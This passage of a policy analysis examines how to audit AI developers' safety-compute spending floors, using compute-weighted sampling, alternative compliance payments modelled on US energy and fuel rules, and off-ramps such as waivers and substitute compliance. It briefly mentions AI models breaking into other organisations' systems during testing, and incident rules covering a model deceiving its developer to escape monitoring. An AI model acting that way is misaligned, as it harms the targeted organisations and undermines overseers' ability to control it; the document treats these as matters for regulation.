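The accounts also need to track individual computing jobs. Anthropic describes its chips as "a single, fungible pool" in its IPO filing, which Gan quotes. A chip might run a safety experiment in the morning and process customers' queries in the afternoon, so an inspector could learn little by visiting a data centre and counting the safety team's machines.

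The job log that Dean and Larsen propose would record each research job's owner, the type of chip it used, the time it ran, and its code and data. It would also identify any AI agent that started the job. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, too many for people to label all of their jobs by hand. Dean and Larsen would therefore have AI models classify some of the jobs and people classify the rest.

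Companies already hold some evidence that auditors could use. At OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). An auditor could compare these applications with what the company later told the regulator. If an application promised a better coding model and the accounts describe the same project as safety research, the company would need to explain the discrepancy. Staff would word their applications more carefully once they knew that auditors read them, but they would still have to persuade executives who care about the product.

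Auditors have to check for unreported computing jobs as well as mislabeled ones. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the task into verifying that the compute auditors can see matches the company's claims and verifying that there is no other compute they cannot see. Suppose a company reports 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for safety, which meets a 5 percent floor exactly. If it also trains models on 20,000 chips rented through a partner and left out of its accounts, the true share is 4.2 percent. Examining the 5,000 safety chips would not reveal this, so auditors would need to compare the accounts with chip purchases, leases and cloud contracts.

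### Checking a sample of jobs

An auditor can't examine every job, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a lot. Suppose the auditor draws 59 jobs from those that the company has labelled as safety work, looks at the code, data and results of each, and finds no wrong labels. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong, each draw would have a 95 percent chance of picking a correct one. The chance of picking 59 correct ones in a row would be

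0.95^59 = 4.8%

If 5 percent or more of the jobs were mislabelled, a random sample of 59 would have less than a 5 percent chance of containing no mistakes. An auditor who finds none in such a sample can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true figure is below 5 percent. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance is 5.1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 percent of jobs are mislabelled would take 299 jobs without a mistake. If the auditor decides in advance to tolerate one mistake, the 5 percent standard requires 93 jobs.

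This result applies to the number of jobs, but a compute floor applies to the amount of compute used. Suppose a company labels 1,000 jobs as safety work. Of these, 990 are real safety experiments that use 1 chip-hour each, and 10 are capability training runs that use 1,000 chip-hours each. Only 1 percent of the jobs are mislabelled, but they account for 91 percent of the compute. If every job is equally likely to be selected, a sample of 59 will miss all ten training runs more than half the time.

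The auditor can solve this by sampling chip-hours instead of jobs. She lists all 10,990 chip-hours, picks 59 at random, and examines the job each one belongs to. A job that used 1,000 chip-hours is then 1,000 times as likely to be picked as a job that used one, and the sample is almost certain to include several of the training runs. If all 59 chip-hours belong to real safety work, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the *compute* is mislabelled. Financial auditors use much the same method when they sample dollars instead of invoices.

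Weighting the sample by compute also removes an easy way to cheat. If every job had an equal chance of selection, a company could hide a few large training runs among thousands of tiny but real safety experiments. With weighting, those experiments would hardly change the odds of selecting the large runs. The company should also have to finalize its labels before the draw, and the auditor should choose the random numbers, so that the company can't correct only the labels of jobs it knows will be audited.

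Even if auditors find no errors in a sample, the law has to allow for a margin of error. If a company reports a safety share of 5 percent and up to 5 percent of that compute might be mislabelled, its true share could be as low as 4.75 percent. The company would have to report about 5.3 percent for the regulator to be confident that it met a 5 percent floor.

Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish descriptions of around 30 non-capability projects in every disclosure, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If none of the 30 were mislabelled, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that less than about 10 percent of the non-capability compute was mislabelled. But disclosures might come out every two weeks, which would give about 780 draws a year, enough to detect even a small amount of persistent mislabelling.

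They concede that their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat under a mandatory slowdown, and they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, it would be acceptable for their example, checking that capability research has fallen from 64 percent of compute to about 20 percent. But it would be larger than an entire 5 percent safety floor, so a floor this small would need more accurate accounts than a cap on capability research does.

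Sampling also works only if the auditor can recognise a wrong label. If companies relabelled as much as the Chinese firms that Chen and colleagues studied, about 24 percent, a sample of 59 jobs would almost certainly contain several false claims, but she would still have to spot them. If she catches only half of the mislabelled jobs in her sample, a company that has mislabelled 5 percent of its safety compute will pass 22 percent of the time, and she would need to sample 119 jobs to regain 95 percent confidence. A regulator could measure how many she catches by adding test cases to the sample, such as old capability projects redescribed as safety research.

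## Cost caps and alternative compliance payments

Even a regulator with perfect accounts can't know in advance what a spending floor will cost. If chips or researchers become scarce, meeting the required percentage might force a developer to give up far more business than lawmakers expected. US states faced a similar problem when they required electricity suppliers to buy renewable power, and they limited the cost with caps and alternative compliance payments.

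### Certificates and payments in electricity markets

Twenty-seven states and Washington DC have such a rule, called a renewable portfolio standard, according to Barbose's (2026) status report for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards*. In most of these states, the minimum share of renewable power is currently between 10 and 40 percent.

Power from a wind farm mixes with other power on the grid, so a supplier can't show that its own customers used it. States therefore count certificates. A wind farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell the certificates separately from the electricity. Each year, a supplier must retire enough certificates to cover its percentage, so that nobody can use them again. The supplier can save spare certificates for later years.

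Many states also let a supplier pay a fee instead of buying certificates. A supplier that sells 1 million megawatt-hours under a 30 percent standard needs 300,000 certificates. If it buys only 200,000 and the fee is $40 for each missing one, it can comply in full by paying $4 million. The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *Notices and Updates* lists a 2026 rate of $40 for the state's main class of renewable power.

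The payment also caps the price of certificates, because no supplier would buy one for $45 when it could pay the state $40. Barbose found that certificates in New England traded near $40 over the past year, just below the payment in the larger state markets.

States set different rates for different kinds of power. In 2026, Maryland charges $24.75 for a missing certificate in its main category, $45 for solar and $90 for geothermal, but $2 for power used in manufacturing. Rates also change over time. The main rate in Massachusetts rose with inflation from $50 in 2003 to $71.57 in 2020, and the state then cut it in steps to $40 by 2023.

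Complying with the standards costs about 5 percent of customers' electricity bills on average, but less than 1 percent in seven states and more than 10 percent in four. With a few exceptions, states have met their targets in recent years.

### How a low payment changed the outcome in Maryland

Maryland is one of the exceptions. The table uses figures from the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard* (2025). Tier 1 is the state's main category of renewable power, and the Tier 1 prices in the table exclude solar.

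| Year | Certificates retired | Average price of a Tier 1 certificate | Payments by suppliers | Total cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14.3 million | $8.24 | $0.05 million | $223 million |
| 2022 | 16.2 million | $17.80 | $87 million | $439 million |
| 2023 | 7.9 million | $24.61 | $320 million | $564 million |
| 2024 | 7.0 million | $27.09 | $365 million | $617 million |

In 2024, the payment for a missing Tier 1 certificate was $27.50, and certificates often cost more when suppliers were looking to buy. Many suppliers paid the state instead, and certificates covered only 36 percent of that year's total obligation.

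Higher compliance payments in neighbouring states made Maryland's shortage worse. Generators in the region can sell to suppliers in several states, so certificates tend to go where the payment is highest. Of the certificates from Maryland wind farms that suppliers used to meet state standards in 2024, 60 percent went to New Jersey and only 13 percent stayed in Maryland. Barbose also blames low payments for the large shortfalls in Maryland and Delaware.

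The region did not necessarily produce less renewable power as a result, because the wind farms kept running and sold their certificates elsewhere. But between 2022 and 2024 the cost to Maryland's suppliers rose by 41 percent, while the number of certificates they retired fell by more than half. An alternative compliance payment limits the price of each unit, but the total cost can still rise as certificates get more expensive and the requirement grows.

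Maryland may soon have a similar problem with solar power. Its solar requirement will rise from 6.5 percent of sales in 2024 to 14.5 percent in 2030, while the payment falls from $60 to $22.50. Solar certificates cost $58.56 on average in 2024. Unless they become much cheaper, most suppliers will make the payment instead of buying certificates, and the higher requirement will raise money for the state but add little solar power.

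### Where the money goes

In Massachusetts, alternative compliance payments go to the state's Clean Energy Center, and regulations require the center to keep them in a separate account. Maryland puts the payments it collects into a clean energy fund, mainly for grants and loans to new renewable projects that benefit poorer or underserved communities.

Maryland collected alternative compliance payments faster than it could spend them. The unspent balance reached $418 million in fiscal year 2025, according to the Maryland General Assembly's budget analysis, *Maryland Energy Administration* (2026). The agency that awards the grants also cancelled $39 million of spending that year across all its funding sources, saying that too few people had applied.

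A government with a deficit may be tempted to use a large unspent balance for other purposes. In 2026, Maryland's governor proposed moving $259 million of the payments to the state's general budget. Negotiators from the two chambers kept the transfer in the version they agreed on, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Conference Committee Summary Report on Senate Bill 282* (2026). In total, the state took more than $700 million from the clean energy fund to fill budget gaps and pay for rebates on electricity bills, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland Passes Energy Bill That Delivers Short-Term Relief* (2026). This was the second year in a row that the state used the fund to fill budget gaps.

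### Three ways to write a cost cap

A cost cap can limit the price of individual contracts, the increase in customers' bills or the total that a public fund may spend. Clean Energy Group's *Limiting the Cost of Renewables* (2012) lists all three alongside compliance payments.

Delaware's environment department, DNREC, can freeze the standard if compliance costs more than 3 percent of what customers pay for electricity, or if the solar part costs more than 1 percent. The freeze takes effect only if an official decides to impose it.

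An AI law could copy any of these forms. It could suspend a spending floor when meeting it would cost more than 3 percent of a developer's revenue, when the price of renting a chip passed a set level, or when the developer had spent a fixed sum. The revenue cap would excuse start-ups without sales, just as a floor based on revenue would.

Cost caps are harder to administer than alternative compliance payments because someone has to measure the extra cost. If a utility signs a long contract with a wind farm, the extra cost is the contract price minus what the same power would otherwise have cost, and nobody can observe the second figure. Barbose notes that utilities and regulators estimate it in different ways. Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, says that cost limits make the standards more complicated and less certain, and sometimes fail to limit costs as intended.

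States where suppliers trade certificates tend to use alternative compliance payments, while many states with traditional regulated utilities cap the effect on bills, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Limiting the Cost of Renewables* (2012). One likely reason is that regulators already review those utilities' costs. Nobody reviews AI developers' costs in the same way, so a payment would probably be easier to introduce for them than a cap.

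### A penalty that fell to zero

A legislature can change the payment rate without changing the rest of the law. This happened to US fuel economy rules, which date from 1975 and set the average miles per gallon that a carmaker's new vehicles must achieve. A carmaker that fell short paid a penalty on each vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon by which its average missed the standard. At a hypothetical $15 per tenth, a company that sold 1 million cars and missed the standard by 2 miles per gallon would have owed $300 per car, or $300 million.

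Legally, the fuel economy penalty was a fine for breaking the rule, whereas an electricity supplier that makes an alternative compliance payment has complied. But some carmakers paid the penalty year after year, much like a fee. Stellantis, the parent company of Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020 after earlier penalties of nearly $400 million (Shepardson, 2025, *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties*). General Motors paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017.

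In July 2025, Congress reset the maximum penalty for violating Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards to $0.00. Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* explains that the statute and its regulations otherwise stayed in place, so carmakers still had a legal duty to comply but faced no fine if they didn't. The government also told them they would face no penalties for the previous three years, which left any company that had spent money to comply in those years worse off than a competitor that had not. In December, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy* (2025) announced a reset of the standards themselves.

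An AI law could make the payment option lapse if the rate fell below a stated minimum, and developers would again have to do the required safety work. Lawmakers could still repeal the minimum, but they would have to do so openly.

### Prices and quantities

*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, analyses the choice between fixing a price and fixing a quantity when a regulator must commit before it knows what compliance will cost. A regulator that fixes the quantity knows how much work companies will do but not what they will spend. If it fixes a price instead, each company works until the next unit would cost more than that price, so the regulator knows the most that any unit will cost but not how much work companies will do.

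Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on how quickly costs rise and benefits fall as companies do more. If both change in a straight line, the average advantage of the price is

advantage = σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ 2*c*²

Here *c* is how much the cost of the next unit rises with each unit done, *b* is how much the benefit of that next unit falls, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. The price is better when *c* is larger than *b*.

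In a hypothetical example, a regulator expects the first dollar of extra safety work to cost a developer a net 50 cents. It expects the net cost of the next dollar to rise by 0.2 cents with each million dollars of work done. The true net cost could be 20 cents higher or lower at every level of work. If each dollar of work is worth $1.00 to society, the regulator's best guess is to require $250 million of work or to set a price of $1.00.

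If costs turn out higher, a developer facing the price stops at $150 million and avoids $100 million of work that would have cost, on average, 10 cents per dollar more than it was worth. If costs turn out lower, the developer continues to $350 million, and the extra work is worth 10 cents per dollar more than it costs. In both cases, the price yields $10 million more in net benefit than the fixed quantity.

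The result reverses if the benefit falls quickly, for example by 0.6 cents for each extra million. When costs are high, the developer still stops at $150 million. But the next $100 million of work would have been worth $1.30 per dollar on average and cost $1.10, so the price is worse by $20 million.

Benefits could fall this steeply in AI safety if safeguards fail below some minimum amount of work. For instance, a developer might need a certain amount of research before its monitor catches any dangerous agents, and in that case requiring a fixed quantity is much safer than setting a price. In Gan's model, by contrast, risk falls gradually as the safety share of compute grows. A price is easier to defend if real safety research also has gradual returns, but nobody has measured them.

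The formula also assumes that surprises about costs are unrelated to surprises about benefits, but in AI they could easily be correlated. A sudden jump in what models can do would make chips more valuable for other purposes, which raises the cost of using them for safety work, and could also make the models more dangerous. With a fixed price, developers would then do less safety work just as it became more important.

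An alternative compliance payment combines a fixed quantity with a price. As long as the next dollar of safety work costs less than the payment, the developer is better off doing the work, and the floor acts as a fixed quantity. Once the work costs more than the payment, the developer is better off paying, and the floor acts as a price.

### A developer that is $400 million short

The same cost figures show how much depends on the rate. Imagine a developer that is $400 million short of its safety floor. After subtracting whatever the research does for its products, the net cost in dollars of its next dollar of safety work is

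0.5 + 0.002*x*

where *x* is how many million dollars of the missing work it has already done. The first dollar costs 50 cents, perhaps because the research is partly useful to the business. The last dollar of the $400 million costs $1.30, perhaps because the developer has to take chips from paying customers.

If the payment is $1.00 for each dollar short, the developer works until the next dollar would cost $1.00:

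0.5 + 0.002*x* = 1.00, so *x* = 250

The developer does $250 million of safety work and pays $150 million for the rest. If the payment is $0.60 per dollar of work not done, the same calculation gives *x* = 50, so the developer does only $50 million of work and pays $210 million for the remaining $350 million. Even if the whole payment goes to safety research, total safety spending is $260 million instead of $400 million.

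A cap works on the total net cost, which is the sum of the costs of all the dollars spent:

total net cost = 0.5*x* + 0.001*x*²

With a cap of $200 million and no payment option, the developer stops at *x* ≈ 262, where this sum reaches 200, and nobody funds the other $138 million.

| Rule | Work by the developer | Payment | Total for safety | Net cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full floor, no relief | $400 million | None | $400 million | $360 million |
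| Payment of $1.00 | $250 million | $150 million | $400 million | $337.5 million |
| Payment of $0.60 | $50 million | $210 million | $260 million | $237.5 million |
| Cap of $200 million | $262 million | None | $262 million | $200 million |

A payment rate of $1.00 saves the developer $22.5 million without reducing the money for safety. At any lower rate, less than $400 million goes to safety, and at $1.30 or more the developer does all the work itself. Congress set the rate for fuel economy at zero, and at that rate this developer would do none of the work.

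The cap and the $0.60 payment raise almost the same total but fund very different research. The recipients of the payment do about four fifths of the work it funds, whereas all of the work under the cap happens inside the company.

The cap also gives the developer a reason to exaggerate its costs. If it convinced the regulator that the first dollar cost 80 cents instead of 50, it could stop at $200 million of work, at an actual net cost of only $140 million. With an alternative compliance payment, the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's costs, because the developer itself compares them with the payment rate.

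A government seeking to maximize revenue would set the rate at about 65 cents, which would raise $211 million and leave the developer doing only $75 million of work. Maryland used its payments to fill a budget gap, so it seems wise not to let anyone who would gain from the revenue set the rate.

If the spending floor is measured in compute, the payment rate also has to follow the price of chips. Suppose a developer owes $3 for each missing chip-hour while customers pay $5 to rent one. The developer will rent the chips to customers and make the payment unless the safety work is worth at least $2 an hour to it. Linking the rate to the general price level, as Massachusetts did until 2020, would not help much, because chip prices can move very differently from other prices.

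### Selling surplus safety work

Electricity suppliers can also comply by buying certificates, so an AI law could let a developer that exceeds its spending floor sell the surplus to one that falls short. Trading would be a bad idea with so few companies. Suppose two developers must each spend $400 million on safety work, and one already spends $600 million while the other spends $200 million. Without trading, the second has to double its spending, which raises the total from $800 million to $1 billion. If it can buy the first developer's $200 million surplus instead, the total stays at $800 million unless the seller spends the proceeds on more safety work.

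Renewable standards have a similar weakness where renewable power is plentiful. Texas met its final target in 2008, seven years early, and Barbose attributes none of the state's renewable growth since then to the standard.

### Who should spend the payments

The general budget would be the worst recipient, because the developer would have paid to skip safety work that no one else would then do. A separate account, like the one in Massachusetts, gives some protection, but Maryland moved $259 million of its payments out of a dedicated account despite legal limits on the account's use. Governments would find it harder to divert payments that went directly to an independent foundation.

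Developers could instead choose the recipients, as they would when donating compute under the AI Futures Project's plan. This would avoid the delay of setting up a grant programme. But a group that hopes for another donation has an incentive not to publish results that embarrass the donor. Pooling all developers' payments and letting independent experts award the grants would weaken this incentive.

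Maryland's newest approach is to distribute $100 million a year of its alternative compliance payments by auction for two years, according to *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026* (DeMarco, 2026). Renewable energy developers will compete on price, and as far as possible the money will go only to projects that could not proceed without it. That last condition would suit AI safety grants well, since some applicants will already have funding for the same research. Choosing the lowest bidder would not, because safety experiments, unlike megawatt-hours, vary in quality, and a cheap one may be worthless.

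Outside safety groups also need time to spend the money, since they can't hire any faster than the developers' own teams. The account should be able to hold money for several years, much as India lets companies set aside unspent corporate social responsibility funds for ongoing projects.

### Work on unreleased models

Outside researchers can do much useful safety work without a developer's help. They can study models whose weights are public, invent methods for detecting deception and build tests that every developer can use. They may also be more willing than a developer's staff to publish bad news, and their results are available to all developers.

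But some of the most urgent work concerns models that only the developer has. The incidents in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems began during testing or internal use. Researchers with access only to released models can't find out why an unreleased one did this, or test a new monitor on the agents the developer uses for its own research.

If a dollar spent outside is worth only half as much as a dollar spent by the developer, the $1.00 payment no longer makes up for the missing work. The $150 million payment is worth only $75 million of the developer's own work, so the total is equivalent to $325 million of safety work instead of $400 million. A payment of $1.20 would reduce the loss, because the developer would then do $350 million of work itself and pay $60 million, for the equivalent of $380 million.

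The law could instead make the outside work more valuable. A developer that chose to pay might have to give the funded researchers secure access to its unreleased models and supply part of the payment as computing time on its own systems. The computing time would also help researchers who have money but cannot find chips to rent. The developer would worry about leaks, so researchers might have to work on its premises and let it check their papers for trade secrets before publication. That check would need a time limit and an independent referee, or the developer could use it to delay criticism.

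### Whether companies would buy permission to be unsafe

Critics could fairly object that a payment lets a rich company buy its way out of being careful. Anthropic already spends billions of dollars on compute every quarter, so a leading developer might regard $400 million as a minor cost of staying ahead. The comparison with electricity is also weak here. Wind power has much the same effect on the climate whichever supplier buys it, but if a developer neglects its safety work and pays a university to do some, the university's research may not make that developer's next model any safer.

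A law can answer much of this objection by allowing the payment to replace only research spending. Every developer would still have to run the required safety evaluations, monitor its agents, secure its model weights and keep its safeguards in place. General research produces knowledge that any developer can use, wherever the research happens, but a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons protects the public only if the developer runs it on the model it is about to release. Limiting the payment to research also fits with keeping monitoring and security separate from the spending floor in the developer's accounts.

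The separation isn't perfect, because a company that always pays may end up with too few researchers who understand its own models, and its compulsory tests and safeguards will then get worse. The law could therefore limit how much of the floor a payment can cover. If the developer in the example could pay for at most a quarter of its shortfall, it would have to do $300 million of the work itself. At a rate of $0.60, it would pay $60 million for the remaining $100 million, so $360 million would go to safety instead of $260 million.

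## Off-ramps: waivers, deadlines and substitute compliance

A compliance payment helps a developer when the required safety work costs too much. Laws provide off-ramps for cases where a payment is less useful because there isn't enough worthwhile work to do, a slow regulator is delaying a product, or another government already requires the same report.

An off-ramp that is too easy to use lets companies avoid the duty every year. But if the law has no usable off-ramp, companies face a duty they can't perform, and their complaints may persuade legislators to repeal the whole law.

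The first two rows of the table come from US fuel law and the rest from AI laws, proposals and company policies.

| Off-ramp | Who invokes it | On what evidence | For how long | What the company still owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver for severe harm | A state, a regulated company or the regulator | The duty itself would cause the harm | One year, renewable | Whatever the regulator did not waive |
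| Waiver for shortage | The regulator | Expected supply is below the requirement | One year | The amount that supply allows |
| Missed deadline | The developer | The evaluator has not finished on time | For good, for that model | No further wait before release |
| Substitute compliance | The developer, once the regulator approves another rule | The other rule is equivalent or stricter | Until either of them withdraws | Everything in the other rule |
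| Rival clause | The developer | A rival lacks comparable safeguards | As long as the developer decides | Weaker safeguards and, in some versions, a public explanation |
| Sunset | Nobody | The date | For good, unless legislators renew the duty | Nothing |
| Conditional start | An official | The condition now holds, such as a cheap compliance tool | Until the official certifies it | Nothing before the start |

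### Waivers in the fuel standard

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners and importers of gasoline and diesel to use a minimum amount of biofuel, which they prove with tradable credits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, may reduce the national requirement if domestic supply is inadequate, or if enforcing the requirement would "severely harm" the economy or environment, even in a single state or region. It must invite public comment first and decide on a petition for a reduction within 90 days.

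In April 2008, Texas asked EPA to waive half the renewable fuel requirement for a year, because demand for ethanol was raising the price of corn and hurting livestock farmers and shoppers. EPA refused and explained its reading of the law in the Federal Register (2008). Texas had argued that the requirement only needed to contribute significantly to the harm, but EPA said the requirement itself had to cause it. EPA also read "would" in the law as requiring a high degree of confidence, "severely" as requiring a high level of harm, and "may" as allowing it to refuse even if Texas proved its case.

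EPA tested the claim with an economic model, comparing about 1,000 possible years with and without a waiver under different oil prices, crop yields and other conditions. In 76 percent of them, the waiver made no difference because fuel companies wanted more ethanol than the law required. In the rest, it would have lowered the price of corn by about 30 cents a bushel on average and raised the price of fuel by about a cent a gallon.

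This test is strict, and biofuel producers want to keep it that way. When fuel companies and states sought waivers during the pandemic, the trade group Growth Energy (2021) objected that Covid, not the fuel standard, had caused the hardship. The group had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the standard's design supports it, because each company's obligation is a percentage of the fuel it sells and so shrinks when sales fall.

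A compute floor works the same way. If a developer expected 100,000 chips and can get only 60,000, a 5 percent floor falls from 5,000 chips to 3,000 without any waiver. A chip shortage is therefore a poor reason to waive a percentage floor. A shortage of researchers or worthwhile experiments is a better reason, because the floor does not adjust to either.

Fuel law gives EPA no discretion when one product, cellulosic biofuel, runs short. If EPA projects that production will fall below the requirement, it must cut the requirement to match and offer companies credits at a price set by formula. The price is the higher of 25 cents a gallon or the gap between $3 and the wholesale price of gasoline, adjusted for inflation. With gasoline at $2.20, a credit would cost 80 cents before the adjustment. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) cut the 2025 requirement in this way from 1.38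 to 1.21 billion credits. EPA had proposed a cut in June 2025 but did not make it final until April 2026, after the year had ended.

An automatic cut is harder to abuse than a discretionary one if the companies that benefit can't influence the forecast. AI developers could influence it, because they would be the main source of information on how much useful safety research was available, and they would owe less if they reported less of it.

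Congress also required EPA to revise the statutory amounts for later years if it waived at least 20 percent of an amount two years in a row, or at least half of it in a single year. An AI law could include a similar rule. A spending floor that needs a waiver every year is probably too high, and lowering it openly would be better than continuing to waive it.

Small refineries have the easiest way out of fuel law's requirements. They can request an exemption at any time because of "disproportionate economic hardship". EPA decided 175 of these petitions in August 2025 and another 16 that November, granting many in full or in part. To protect demand for biofuel, it then raised everyone's requirements for 2026 and 2027 to make up 70 percent of the amounts it had excused for 2023 to 2025. The increase was 0.99 billion credits for 2026 and 1.04 billion for 2027, according to OPIS's *EPA Releases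 Full Guidance on Record High RVO for 2026, 2027*. The refiners' association, AFPM, has asked a federal appeals court to review the rule containing this increase (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

Shifting one company's exempted obligation onto the rest would be much worse with three AI developers than with a whole refining industry, since two careful companies would have to do the third's work as well as their own. The fuel law's deficit rule is a better model for AI. It lets a company that can't get enough credits carry the shortfall into the next year, when the same company must make it up and also meet the new requirement in full.

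### When the evaluator is late

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would send the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing before public release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the text and comments on each provision. The center could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer "should be permitted to deploy without penalty".

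A decent argument for the deadline is that without one, a regulator with no power to block a model could still stop it by never finishing the test. But Khan points out that a deadline makes the testing requirement weakest when the center is busiest. Suppose the center tests one model at a time, takes three weeks over each and has a 45-day deadline. If five developers submit models in the same week, it finishes two in time, and the other three can go on sale untested. A developer that expected an embarrassing result might even wait for a busy week to submit its model, in the hope of avoiding the test.

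Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In this example, an extra 30 days would let the center finish only one more model, so it would also need more staff. A draft House bill would give the center roughly $100 million a year, and Khan expects the cost of hiring experts away from industry to limit it more than the cost of compute will.

The phrase "other constraints" is also a problem because it could cover delays the developer caused by providing access slowly. The clock should start only when the center has everything it needs.

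Under the fuel standard, a late decision has the opposite effect. EPA took 104 days to decide the Texas petition, two weeks longer than the law allowed, according to the dates in its *Denial of the State of Texas Request for a Waiver*. The delay did not result in a waiver. Fuel companies still owed the full amount while the petition was pending, and EPA then denied it.

The better default depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. If a developer asks whether an interpretability project counts towards its spending floor and hears nothing for 60 days, it can reasonably count the project and correct the accounts later. If a released model helps someone make a pathogen, the harm can't be undone, so a missed deadline for a model could instead allow release only to a small group of vetted customers until the test is complete.

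A late evaluation would matter more under the federal framework that Anthropic published eight days after OpenAI's, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. If that framework also released developers from the requirement when the evaluator was late, an overloaded agency would lose its power to stop a dangerous model, whereas under OpenAI's plan it would lose only the chance to publish its findings first.

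### Meeting another government's rule

California's *SB 53* already contains a narrow off-ramp of this kind. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule complies with the state's reporting rule to the extent that it follows the federal one.

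Substitute compliance has strong safeguards. A developer that uses it violates California's law if it breaks the federal rule, even if the federal document is only guidance that only California could enforce. The office must also withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent. The main drawback is that California may receive less information, because the federal rule doesn't have to require reports to the state.

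Equivalence can be difficult to judge. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, would set its own incident-reporting rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft has the same 15-day deadline as California and would also cover incidents that have not yet harmed anyone, but it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which California includes. If Congress passed these rules and left California's law in place, the office would have to decide whether rules that are broader in one respect and narrower in another are equivalent.

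Spending floors would be even harder to compare. Suppose California required 5 percent of all compute and New York required 8 percent of research compute. For a developer that uses 55 percent of its compute for research, New York's rule comes to 4.4 percent of the total, so California's is stricter. If research grows to 70 percent, New York's comes to 5.6 percent and becomes the stricter rule. The simplest solution is to let the same safety work count in both states and require the developer to meet whichever figure is higher that year. Otherwise the developer might have to do nearly twice as much safety research to satisfy two laws with the same purpose.

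For substitute compliance, the European Union uses an approved code, while California uses another government's rule. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act lets developers of the most capable models rely on a code of practice to "demonstrate compliance with" their duties. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. This gives companies a clear route and leaves room for a better method. But a code written for this year's models may still count as evidence of compliance after the risks have changed.

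O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a similar benefit for companies that use approved AI tools for compliance work. A regulator might inspect them less often, or presume they had complied unless it found evidence otherwise. A company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose the benefit.

### If a rival goes ahead

Some developers have written off-ramps into their own safety frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let the company lower its safeguards in similar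 circumstances, but it would then also have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, saying that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

A clause can let a company relax its safety rules if a rival releases a dangerous model without good enough safeguards. Once such a model is available, holding back a second one sometimes prevents little harm and gives customers to the less careful company. But the company that gains from relaxing its rules also judges whether the rival's safeguards are good enough, often with little information about them. Two companies with the same clause could each relax their rules because of the other.

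These clauses have legal consequences in California, which can fine a large frontier developer for failing to follow its own framework. If the framework contains a rival clause, the developer can weaken its safeguards and still comply. It can also delete the commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law mainly ensures that the public finds out.

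A spending floor has less need for a rival clause because every developer within the law's reach has the same duty. If one developer ignores it, the government should enforce the rule against that company rather than excuse the others. The government should also decide whether the conduct of foreign rivals justifies an exemption, since it is better placed than a developer to judge what they are doing.

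Suspending a small floor would also save little time. In Gan's model, moving all 5 percent of compute from safety to capability research would raise capability research from 50 to 55 percent of compute and speed up progress by about 5 percent, saving less than a month out of 18. Suspending a 25 percent floor would free much more compute, so the argument for an exit would be stronger.

### Sunsets and late starts

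The sunset in the Great American AI Act draft applies to a ban on state laws. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. After that, they could enforce them again unless Congress extended the ban.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, would accept replacing state rules on transparency, incident reports and audits, one for one, with stronger federal versions. He doubts that courts would read the draft as narrowly as that, because no existing law that overrides state rules uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The draft could override Becker's proposed spending floor in California, since setting how companies divide their research looks like regulating development. Bullock's list of the draft's main provisions on catastrophic risk includes no floor to replace it.

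Khan also warns that if Congress cancels the state laws before the federal evaluators have working methods, developers will be subject to neither state law nor federal evaluation in the meantime. To guard against this, ARI would let federal law displace state law only where the federal rules were mandatory, enforceable and independently checked.

A sunset on a spending floor would force legislators to revisit a percentage that may be badly out of date after three years. It would also discourage companies from hiring researchers for long projects as the expiry date approached. The law could avoid this by requiring the review at least a year before the floor expires, so that safety teams know in time whether their budgets will continue.

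A law can also delay when a duty takes effect. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual third-party audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement. Setting a fixed date in advance requires lawmakers to guess when people will be ready to comply.

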